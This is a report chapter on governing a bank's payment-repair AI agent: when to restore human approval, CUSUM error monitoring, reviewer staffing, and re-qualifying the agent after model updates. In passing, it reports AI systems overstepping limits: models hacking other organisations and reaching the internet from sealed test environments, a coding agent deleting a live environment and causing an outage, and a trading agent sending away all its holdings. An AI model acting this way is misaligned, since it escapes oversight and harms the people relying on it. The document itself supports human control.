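Cost is a legitimate reason to remove approval. If an agent makes only one severe error in 16,000 repairs, a £1.50 review prevents an average loss of 15p, and a bank that kept reviewing everything would waste most of what it spends on review. But because the saving is certain and immediate, a bank may remove approval before it has enough evidence that the agent is good enough.

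Requiring approval only for exceptions, rather than for every action, would save the invented bank about £2,000 a day, or £500,000 a year. Spending another 20 working days gathering evidence would therefore cost about £40,000. The bank could lose slightly more than that to a place-name fault in one day at that stage, and many times more in a day without the £1,000 limit, so a month's delay is seldom a good reason to skip a test.

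If the bank promises the savings for the next financial year before the evidence is in, the head of payment operations will find it hard to report that the agent failed. Cutting staff early can also help the agent pass, because the remaining reviewers would probably miss more of its errors. With three reviewers instead of five, each would face 667 proposals a day and have 43 seconds for each instead of a minute. The bank can avoid both problems by budgeting for full review until the executive signs, and by measuring the detection rate again whenever the number of reviewers changes.

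## Restoring approval after errors and incidents

A bank that cuts its review team after promoting an agent may have no reviewers left when the agent starts to fail. Before the executive signs off on the promotion, the bank should therefore decide which events restore human approval, who can order it and who will do the reviews.

Many banks seem unsure how to handle AI failures. In the first half of 2026, Wolters Kluwer asked 230 American banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Of the respondents, 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* adds the two figures together in its headline, which overstates the finding, because a bank can have a working switch and still consider it a weak area. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation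 officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told the newspaper that the real question is whether a bank would know when to use the switch.

### Which warnings should act automatically

The table gives possible rules for the invented bank.

| Warning | Automatic response | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| One severe error | Hold payments that share its features, such as the same destination bank | Whether to restore approval for the whole permission |
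| Error rate above a preset limit | Restore approval for the whole permission | When the agent can start to requalify |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Send each such payment to an employee | Whether a rise in their number calls for wider approval |
| Failure of logging or monitoring | Stop the agent from releasing payments | Whether the bank can reconstruct the missing records |
| Near miss | None | Whether the same fault could cause a severe error |
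| Incident at another firm using the same model | None | Whether the bank's agent could fail in the same way |

A single severe error is a poor reason to restore approval for everything. Suppose the agent now releases all 2,000 repairs a day and makes a severe error in 0.05% of them, slightly better than the target of one in 1,600. It makes about one severe error a day, and one appears in the 5% retained sample about every 20 working days. If the bank restored full approval each time, it would suspend the agent's permission about once a month even though the agent was meeting its target. Holding only similar payments requires fewer reviews and protects against a fault that repeats.

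Unlike other errors, one that the agent's permission should have made impossible, such as a changed account number, should automatically restore human approval. Such an error means a technical limit has failed, so the bank no longer knows how much one fault could cost.

Restoring human approval after an error doesn't help when a single action does all the damage. In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency trading agent created by an OpenAI employee, misinterpreted a request for a small donation and sent a social media user its entire holdings, worth $441,000, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The transfer was irreversible, so restoring approval afterward would not have recovered the money. A cap on each transfer would have limited the loss.

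A logging or monitoring failure should stop the agent even if nobody has seen an error. If reviewers stop checking the sample, the error count stays at zero whether or not the agent is making errors.

Deciding whether to restore human approval takes more judgement after a near miss. If the agent picks a bank code that no bank uses, the payment comes back and the customer loses only time, but a slightly different code might have sent the money to a stranger. Near misses are more common than severe errors, so they can reveal a fault sooner. But if every near miss restored approval, staff might become reluctant to report them.

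After an incident at another firm, a bank should search its own records for similar ones. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked other organisations. According to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*, Anthropic looked specifically for signs that Claude, like OpenAI's models, had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. If each incident involved one run, a random 5% sample would have had only a 14% chance of including any of them. The two companies used different models, so a bank should search its records even if the other firm has a different supplier.

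### How many errors occur before the sample detects a rise

Suppose the agent's severe error rate rises overnight from 0.05% to 0.5%, or from one error a day to ten. Reviewers check a sample of 100 repairs a day, and we assume for now that they miss nothing. The bank restores approval if they find at least three severe errors in ten working days (1,000 reviews).

At the old rate, those 1,000 reviews would include 0.5 severe errors on average, with a 1.4% chance of three or more. At the new rate, they would include five on average, with about an 87% chance of three or more. If reviewers catch only 60% of the errors in the sample, the chance of an alarm at the new rate falls to 58%. By the end of the ten days, the agent has made about 100 severe errors. At £4,000 each, they cost £400,000, compared with £40,000 at the old rate.

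The 1.4% applies to a single ten-day period. If the bank checks the previous ten days every evening, it will have a false alarm about once every 330 working days, or 16 months. In return, it will detect the rise after about six days on average, when the agent has made about 60 errors instead of 100.

No rule can do much better with so small a sample. At ten errors a day, a 5% sample includes about one error every two days, so the bank waits about six days to see three. Doubling the sample would halve the wait and cost another £150 a day at the usual £1.50 a review. It would also make false alarms more frequent unless the bank changed the rule.

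### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, replaces the fixed period with a running score. The version for yes-or-no outcomes scores each review much as Wald's test does, using a good error rate, p₀, and a bad one, p₁:

new score = max(0, old score + w)

w = ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) after a severe error

w = ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)) after a clean repair

With rates of 0.05% and 0.5%, each severe error adds 2.3 to the score and each day of 100 clean reviews subtracts 0.45. Suppose the bank restores approval when the score reaches 4.6. Errors on the first, third and fifth days would take the score to about 2.3, 3.7 and 5.1, so the bank would restore approval on the fifth day. The effect of an isolated error disappears after about five clean days.

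Because the score cannot fall below zero, the agent cannot build up credit for past good work. Without that floor, a year at the good error rate would lower the score to about −84. If errors then rose tenfold, the score would take about 120 working days just to return to zero.

*Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) explains that statisticians judge charts used to detect changes by the average number of observations before a false alarm and the average number between a real change and the alarm. A chart that rarely gives false alarms is usually slower to detect changes, so designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and then look for the chart that detects changes fastest.

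With a limit of 4.6, the invented bank would have a false alarm about once every 770 working days, or three years, and would detect the tenfold rise in just under seven days on average. Compared with a daily check of the last ten days, the chart more than halves the false alarms, but about seven more errors occur before it detects the rise. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), a paper on hospital-monitoring software, uses a stricter standard in one example, a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. To meet that standard, the bank would need to raise the limit to about 6.6, and detection would take more than nine days.

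A simpler rule of three errors in six days would do about as well as the chart with a limit of 4.6. The chart does much better than rules that judge each day separately. One that required three severe errors in a day's sample would take about 70 working days to detect the rise. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found a similar difference in records of escalator faults and repairs. Its cumulative chart gave enough evidence for an alarm by the 16th observation, while a chart that responded only to large individual deviations did not detect the change.

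The bank should count each error as soon as it is known. In the hospital data studied in *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), the yes-or-no chart signalled problems about a year later than charts that updated continuously. Waiting 20 working days before counting a repair as clean makes sense for a promotion, but waiting that long to count an error would delay the alarm.

### From the alarm to a new permission

Suppose the chart reaches its limit because the agent has begun to misread some of the 60 payments a day that contain an ambiguous place name. The bank doesn't know the cause yet, so it restores human approval for all 2,000 repairs. The payment system should enforce this by blocking anything from the agent's login that an employee hasn't approved. Once the bank confirms that the fault affects only ambiguous place names, it can require approval for just those 60 payments.

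Restoring approval is not enough if reviewers often miss that type of error. In the earlier example, reviewers caught only 30% of plausible but wrong bank codes. If all ten errors a day were of that kind, seven would still reach customers, so employees should repair those payments themselves until the bank has fixed the fault.

The bank next has to deal with payments the agent had already started. Meghji warns that taking an agent offline in the middle of payments, without a fallback, is itself an operational incident, and recommends slowing or restricting the agent before stopping it. The invented bank would sort its open payments into those the agent has not touched, those it has corrected but not released, and those it has released. If a payment's status is unclear, an employee should check with the payment network before sending it again, because paying twice is also a severe error.

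The bank then looks for earlier payments with the same fault. At three minutes each, checking all 20,000 repairs from the past ten days would take 1,000 hours, while checking only the 600 with an ambiguous place name would take 30 hours. The bank should start with the newest of these 600, because that money is the most likely to be recoverable. It should also check a random sample of the other repairs in case the fault is wider than it seems. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, an error rate above 1% among those other repairs is unlikely.

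The search may have to extend to other systems. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues warn that one agent's mistake can become another agent's input. If the payment agent saved the wrong bank code in a customer's file, another agent could use it a month later.

People can disagree about what caused an incident. In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that helps customers track their costs had an outage. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters, engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes, the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error and misconfigured access controls, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, and said such errors could happen with any developer tool.

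Both explanations could be true, because an agent can make a destructive change only if its access allows it. Amazon's new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which brought a second person back into the process. Amazon also reviews incidents whether or not they affected customers, which would be a good rule for a bank's near misses.

The cause determines how much of the old record the bank can still use.

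| Cause | What still counts | What starts again |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads ambiguous place names | Repairs without such names | The record for payments with ambiguous names |
| Monitoring failed for three weeks | The record from before the failure | Those three weeks, unless the bank can review them |
| Reviewers had stopped checking properly | Repairs that another employee has since checked blind | The rest of the record from that period |
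| Nobody can find the cause | Nothing, as evidence for release without approval | The whole record |

Severe errors stay in an agent's record even after the bank fixes their cause. Otherwise, an agent could fail repeatedly and keep a clean record as long as each failure had an explanation.

If the bank has to restart the whole record, collecting the 38,400 clean repairs and waiting for late errors takes about 39 working days. If it restarts the record only for the 60 ambiguous payments a day, collecting even 8,000 clean repairs would take more than six months. But approving those payments takes only three hours a day, so the bank could reasonably keep requiring approval for them indefinitely.

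A bank should not restore an agent's permission to act without human approval just because a score improves. In the simulation by Shihab and colleagues, the policy that cut authority quickly and raised it slowly began raising it again when a combined score recovered. On average, 55% of those increases came while the agent's trust score was still below 0.60, a threshold chosen for the study. The combined score could rise because conditions had become less risky, even if trust remained low. Requiring four good checks in a row instead of two delayed the first increase from 9.5 to 11.7 checks on average, which would be a small delay for a bank to accept.

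Repeatedly removing and restoring approval can eventually let a bad agent qualify. If an agent that only just misses the target has a 5% chance of passing each requalification by luck, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Switching back and forth also makes staffing hard to plan. After a second reversion within a year, the bank could require a longer clean record and have the executive decide whether the permission is worth keeping.

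### Who will do the reviewing

Restoring approval requires enough qualified reviewers. At three minutes each, 2,000 approvals a day take 100 hours. That would require 13 people reviewing for a full eight hours, or about 17 if each has six productive hours. The earlier figure of 33 hours assumed one minute a check, but reviewers who are out of practice and looking for a suspected fault would need longer. Reviewing the 5% sample after promotion takes only five hours a day at the same pace, so the bank might have kept just two reviewers.

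Those two reviewers could properly check about 320 payments a day. The other 1,680 would wait, and the queue would reach 8,400 after a week. If the reviewers tried to clear all 2,000 each day, they would have 29 seconds for each payment, and their approval would mean little. The bank could prioritise the 500 payments above £1,000, but these alone would take 25 hours of review time a day, more than the two reviewers could manage. The bank therefore needs trained people in other departments who can join at short notice.

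Losing the agent entirely would be worse. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable model from public release in June 2026 over cybersecurity concerns, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Anthropic reached an agreement to make the model available two weeks later, with a new safeguard that would reject some harmless requests. A bank whose agent depended on a suspended model would have no proposals to approve, and repairing all 2,000 payments by hand would take about 21 people working eight hours.

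People may also have forgotten how to do the work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) describes an accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees that had used software for seven years to calculate depreciation on its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and produce reports for the tax office. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports, but they came to trust the software and submitted its reports without checking them.

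In 2015 the firm decided to drop the software and return to more manual work, and found that its accountants could no longer do the work properly. Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the accounts. Nobody had made an adjustment that the software used to make automatically, and the firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier. The one employee the firm had relied on to keep up with the rules and train colleagues left soon after the change.

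The evidence comes from interviews at a single firm, in which only a few people described losing the skill themselves. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same case, also cites research that found no loss of skill from other business software. But the case is a close parallel for a bank, because the loss stayed hidden as long as the software worked.

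Employees who only approve the agent's proposals don't get enough practice, because the agent has already done the difficult part. The bank could have employees repair 20 of the 100 payments sampled each day without seeing the agent's answer. This would take an hour and 40 minutes a day and also provide blind checks of the agent's work. If ten trained people took turns, each would repair about ten payments a week. The bank should also hold a drill in which it restores full approval for a day and measures the queue and the detection rate. Sumeet Chabria, a former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production "isn't a control". Chabria also wants the plan to specify who will notify customers and the regulator.

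### When a false alarm is worth the cost

The argument for automatic reversion is speed. In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, accidentally reactivated an old trading program and lost $440 million in 45 minutes, before any committee could have met. A payment agent works more slowly, but the invented bank would still make ten severe errors for each day it spent discussing the alarm.

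A day of full approval costs the bank about £9,000 at three minutes a check. If the tenfold rise is real, reviewers who catch 60% of errors stop six a day, which saves £24,000. Restoring approval for a day while someone investigates pays if the alarm has more than a 37.5% chance of being real. If real rises happen once a year and the chart gives a false alarm once in three years, about 75% of alarms are real, and restoring approval automatically is clearly worthwhile. If real rises happen only once in five years, about 38% of alarms are real, and the bank barely breaks even.

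These figures leave out the harm that delays cause customers. A supplier waiting to be paid may hold back a delivery, and an employee waiting for wages may miss the rent. A Taiwanese case from December 2025 shows how a false alarm can affect a customer, although it involved a bank's AI system for detecting suspicious transactions, not an agent. The system froze a customer's account without a valid reason, according to the OECD's *Bank AI System Error Locks Customer Account, Triggers Public Backlash in Taiwan* (2025). According to a headline in the OECD's collection of press coverage, the customer waited a week for the account to be unfrozen.

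The invented bank can reduce this burden by making automatic reversion quick to review. When the chart reaches its limit, human approval returns immediately, and a manager on call has four hours to look at the errors that triggered it. If the errors share a cause, the manager limits the reversion to the affected payments. If they appear unrelated, approval stays in place for the whole permission until the risk team has checked a larger sample. Any employee in payments or risk can also restore approval without asking anyone, but removing it again requires a new signed promotion.

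## Deciding what the record is worth after a model update

A bank restores human approval after an alarm because the agent has made errors, but a model update can undermine the agent's permission to act without approval before it makes any. The invented bank might log 38,400 clean repairs, enough to justify that permission, and then replace the model that made them. It would then have to decide how much of that record counts for the new version.

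### What can change

The model is only one part of an agent. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe six classes of change that can make an earlier authorisation out of date, including changes to tools, tasks and the controls around the agent. They argue that what matters is whether the changed part can influence a protected action, however small the change. The table applies this to payment repair.

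| Change | Example | Why the old record may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version | It may fail on payments that the old version repaired correctly |
| Instructions | The bank rewrites the rule on ambiguous place names | The new wording may affect other repairs too |
| Tools | The agent gains write access to another field | The agent can now make errors that used to be impossible |
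| Data sources | The bank buys its directory of bank codes from another company | A lookup that used to work may return the wrong code |
| Memory | The agent saves a note after a correction | One wrong note can affect every similar payment |
| Bank policy | Payments to some countries need an extra fraud check | Some repairs that used to be right would now be errors |
| Unannounced change | The supplier alters the system that runs the model | The bank does not know that it needs to check |

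Changing only an agent's instructions can greatly change its behavior. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) gave coding agents old and new versions of the same written guidance. In 80 tasks where the new version added a rule, agents using that version took the required action 23 percentage points more often on average, with the same model. A record from before the revision would have described the agents' later behavior poorly, even though the change was an improvement.

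An agent's memory can become wrong when the tools or systems it uses change. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents that gained their experience on a different version of a tool. In one example, the highest priority is 4 in one version and 1 in the other, so an agent that relies on its experience could mark an urgent request as the least urgent. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) includes a test in which only half of a search index has moved to the new system and the user gets no warning.

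Unannounced changes are the hardest to manage. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse, although the interface customers used had not changed. One bug misrouted up to 16% of requests. In their own small manual test, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. That may have been random variation, since they ran each prompt only three to five times.

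### Better on average, worse on some cases

Suppliers usually release a model because it performs better across many tasks, but a bank cares about one task. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive versions of four model families to judge how well a passage answered a search query, and compared the results with human judgements. They kept the instructions the same. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with people fell from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on another. In 28% of cases, the older model had been right and the newer one was wrong. (The paper calls this 28% of the older model's correct judgements, but agreement fell too far for that, so it must be a share of all judgements.)

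The same update raised agreement slightly when different instructions split each judgement into a list of questions. A bank therefore has to test a new model with the prompt it uses, because the update may have the opposite effect with someone else's.

More ordinary updates also introduced new errors. When grading search results, a newer version of Gemini Flash Lite agreed with people more often overall, but in 5.7% of cases it was wrong where its predecessor had been right. The figure was 2.3% for the small update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Payment repair should be more stable, because grading search results is partly a matter of opinion. But the invented bank's target is so strict that even a thirtieth of 2.3% would exceed it if every such case were a severe error.

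Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a problem that the older model solved and the newer one fails. They studied updates to small open models, including five updates that each raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one programming test, the older models each solved 43 to 125 problems, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those.

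To keep human approval only for the payments an update will break, a bank would have to predict which ones those are. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model or a large shift in the probabilities it assigns, and none worked across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they describe showed a clear net gain, because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right. Many of the warning signs also require access to a model's internal workings, which suppliers of closed models do not provide.

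### Four ways to treat the old record

| Policy | Clean repairs the new version needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 38,400 | Even a trivial change costs weeks of approval |
| No reset | None | New errors reach customers before anyone looks for them |
| Reset by size of change | None or 38,400, depending on the size | A small change can do serious harm |
| Partial credit | Somewhere in between | Someone has to choose the discount |

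The strictest full reset requires fresh authorisation after any change, even to a single byte. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) places this rule at the conservative extreme. If the invented bank corrected a spelling mistake in the agent's prompt, it would go back to full approval for 39 working days while it collected a new record. This would cost about £106,000 more than reviewing only the retained sample and the unusual payments. Staff would soon learn to put off changes, including those that prevent errors.

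A bank that knows the date of a model update has no good reason to wait for its customers to discover the effect. The argument against resetting the record is that new models are usually better and that the retained sample would catch a bad one, but that sample takes about a week to reveal even a tenfold rise in severe errors.

It makes more sense to reset an agent's record by what a change can affect than by the size of the change. A version number or a count of edited lines is a poor measure of risk. One altered line about place names could misdirect 60 payments a day, while a complete rewrite of the agent's daily report might affect none. Under this approach, a new directory of bank codes would cancel the record only for repairs that use the directory, and a new model would put the whole record in question.

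Zhang and Zhang make this workable by listing in advance which changes leave a permission in force. Any other change suspends it. They also set a separate, fixed ceiling on what the agent may do, which the agent's results can never raise. Under their scheme, a better model could not earn a limit above £10,000 just by performing well. Their work is a formal model, and they have not measured how often such a system would suspend an agent unnecessarily.

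Partial credit treats old evidence as worth something, but less than new evidence. In Bayesian terms, the bank builds its prior from a discounted version of the old record. If neither version has made a severe error, and the bank otherwise starts with every error rate equally likely, the formula is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ (1 + new repairs + w × old repairs))

The weight w ranges from 0 (a full reset) to 1 (no reset). Suppose the old version made 10,000 clean repairs, the new one has made 2,000, and w is 0.3. Together they count as 5,000 repairs, so the upper bound is one in 1,670, just inside the target. With only the new version's 2,000 repairs, the bound would be one in 668. These figures assume that errors are independent and reviewers catch every error. With the usual allowances for missed errors and batches, a record of 38,400 old repairs at a weight of 0.5 would halve the number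 of repairs the new version needs to 19,200, or about ten working days.

The discount may not be enough if the old record is very long. At a weight of 0.2, 200,000 old repairs count as 40,000, so the new version would qualify before it had repaired anything. The bank can prevent this by capping the credit for old repairs at, say, half the required number. It should also count old severe errors in full, because at a weight of 0.1, ten wrong payments would count as one.

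As with any prior, the bank should choose how much weight to give the earlier record before it tests the new version, or use a method that relies less on judgement.

### Replaying past payments through both versions

In a paired replay, the bank runs the same past payments through both versions of the agent, and an employee judges the payments on which the versions disagree. Because both versions process the same payments, a difference between them can't come from one having easier cases.

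Suppose the bank replays 2,000 payments and finds 12 that only one version got right. The new version was wrong on nine of these and the old version on three. If the versions were equally reliable, each of the 12 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is:

2 × (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) ÷ 2¹² = 598 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.15

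The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but that does not show that the new version is safe. The new version made six more errors in 2,000 payments, and if all six were severe, the increase alone would be almost five times the target rate. Allowing for chance in how the 12 cases divided, the result is compatible with a range from about two fewer errors to 11 more. A manager who reported "no significant difference" would be correct but could still badly mislead the executive who signs off.

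The bank should next read the nine cases. Nine misspelt towns would matter little, but a single payment to the wrong account would be enough reason to stop. If the cases share a cause, the bank may be able to fix it. It can also replay more payments. If 4,000 payments produced 18 errors made only by the new version and six made only by the old one, the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance would fall to 0.02.

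It also helps to run the old version twice on the same payments and compare the results. Chishti and colleagues found that some answers passed every check in one run and failed in another. If the old version's two runs differed on ten of the 2,000 payments, 12 differences between the old and new versions would be weak evidence that the update changed the agent's behavior.

Paired replay can also carry over part of the old record without an arbitrary weight, because:

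new error rate = old error rate + share only the new version gets wrong − share only the old version gets wrong

The new rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of the first two terms. The bank could divide its target of one in 1,600 equally between them. If the old record shows a rate below one in 3,200, the replay has to show that the new version alone makes a severe error on fewer than one payment in 3,200. With independent errors, this takes about 9,600 replayed payments without such an error. Allowing for batches raises the number to about 46,000. At the same rate of disagreement, employees would have to judge about 276 cases. At five minutes each, that is 23 hours' work, which is less than one day of full approval. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90%.

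The old record is the weak point, because it would need about 77,000 clean repairs to show a failure rate of one in 3,200. If the old version only just met the target, a new version that is any worse will miss it.

Replay also cannot reproduce live consequences. It ends when the agent proposes a repair, so no other bank credits or returns the money, no customer complains and no fraudster tries again with a better forgery. If the new version asks the customer a question that the old one didn't, the file contains no answer. And because each replayed payment starts from a saved file, replay cannot test whether a wrong note saved on Monday would spoil Friday's repairs.

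A policy change needs a different comparison because the bank wants some of the old answers to change. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) develops the revised agent using only the new tests, then measures how many of the old behaviours that should be unchanged still pass. The invented bank could similarly set aside old payments that the new rule should not affect and keep them from the person revising the prompt. Testing the revised agent on those payments can reveal whether the revision accidentally broke how it handles them.

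### When a model changes faster than its record grows

IDC's invoice agent handled 1,240 cases in 90 days. To show a severe-error rate below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 cases without a severe error, which would take six years at that pace. Few models stay in use that long. Google, for example, released four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, in three and a half months of 2026.

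Partial credit does not rescue such a slow record. Suppose the company changes models once a year, after 4,960 cases, and halves the value of its whole record each time. The credit for older versions keeps shrinking, so the record can never be worth more than:

4,960 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 9,920 cases

To reach 30,000 cases, the company would have to carry over more than 83% of the record at every update. But 1,240 cases a quarter is about 20 per working day. At one minute each, an employee could approve a day's cases in 20 minutes, so the company would lose little by never removing approval.

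The invented bank has the opposite problem, because it can gather evidence quickly and would save a lot by removing approval. Its 38,400 repairs take 19 working days, or 39 with the wait for late errors. Most model versions last well beyond that. But if the bank adopted a new model every five weeks, roughly the pace of the Gemini Flash releases, and reset the record each time, the agent would always remain under full approval. The bank should therefore choose when to update, perhaps twice a year, and skip the versions in between.

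### Pinning a version and releasing the next one

Version pinning means the bank keeps using one named version until it decides to change. This gives it time to test a successor while the old version keeps working under its existing permission. The bank could run both versions on each day's 2,000 payments but release only the old version's repairs. At the rate in the replay example, their repairs would differ in a way that mattered about 12 times a day, and checking those differences would take an hour.

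Pinning does not necessarily cover the systems that run the model, where suppliers can introduce faults like those Anthropic described. A nightly replay of 500 old payments would have a 99% chance of revealing a fault that spoiled 1% of payments, but only a 39% chance if the fault spoiled 0.1%. A pinned version also misses improvements, and the supplier will eventually retire it.

The bank therefore needs a notice clause in its contract. Since a complete new record takes about eight weeks, a month's notice is too short. Three months would leave time to run a replay and investigate one failed attempt, provided the supplier keeps both versions available throughout. The clause should cover changes to safety filters and to the systems that run the model, as well as new model versions.

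Chishti and colleagues propose a gate that blocks an update until it meets the customer's thresholds in each category of risk. Once an update passes, the bank could start with a limited release, in which the new version proposes repairs for 200 randomly chosen payments a day and an employee approves each one. If the new version made a severe error in one repair in 160, reviewers who catch 60% of errors would have a 98% chance of catching at least one within five days. Collecting all 38,400 repairs this way would take 192 working days, so a limited release can help find large regressions but is nearly useless for ruling out small ones.

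If the supplier withdraws the old version early, or the bank discovers an unannounced change, the bank should temporarily return to approving every repair. If the rate of severe errors had risen to one in 800, twice the target, three days of approvals would give a 99% chance of catching at least one. Going back to an older model is not necessarily safe either. If the new model has been saving notes, the old model would be working with notes it did not write, and the bank has no track record for that combination.

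### Knight Capital's missing server

Knight Capital's 2012 accident shows how a limited release can fail. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new trading software on its servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody else checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

Knight's new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. On 1 August 2012, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders without checking whether it had already filled them. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight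 ultimately lost more than $460 million. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's staged release did little good. The trading programme that used the setting began only on 1 August, so the earlier stages did not test the setting on live orders. A bank could make the same mistake by releasing a new agent in a quiet week if the difficult payments arrive at the end of the month.

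Before the market opened that morning, an internal system also sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight relied on people to notice problems on its main risk monitor, which could not stop orders. No automatic control enforced the $2 million limit on one account.

The equivalent precautions take the invented bank little work. A second employee checks which version is running on every server, and the log records which version made each repair. The payment system allows only one release for each stopped payment and enforces the daily limit itself.

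### Agents that change during use

Some agents save notes, learn new skills or rewrite their own instructions as they work, so they can change without a new release. Shajari therefore separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current agent. Once an agent has changed from version 17 to version 18, a test of version 17 can still be valid, because its result is still true of that version, but no longer apply to the agent.

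Shajari proposes three responses, which a bank could combine. Suppose the invented bank's agent saves a new note on ambiguous place names:

- The bank requalifies the agent, and employees approve every repair until it has new evidence.
- The bank keeps the permissions whose evidence still applies, and restores approval only for payments with ambiguous place names.
- The bank keeps the whole permission because its earlier tests explicitly covered agents that add notes of this kind.

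Keeping unaffected permissions is the most attractive option when the bank can tell which payments the note will influence. If it can't, requalification is safer. The last option takes the most preparation, because the bank must already have tested how the agent learns, not just one state of its memory.

An authorisation can also go out of date while an action waits in a queue. Shajari numbers each state of the agent's authority and attaches the current number to every authorised action. If the agent's authority changes before the action takes effect, the numbers no longer match and the system rejects the action until it is authorised again. In a simulated trading system, replacing the model with a less-tested one reduced the agent's authority. In a separate test, the system blocked an order whose authorisation was out of date before it reached the simulated broker. The tests did not include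 an agent that learned during use.

An agent that saves notes every day is, in effect, a new version every day, with a record of at most 2,000 repairs. If each new version's record started from zero, the agent could never qualify. The hypothetical bank would do better to stop the agent from using new notes until the next planned release. It could then replay old payments with and without the new notes, discard those that cause errors, and give the resulting version its own number.
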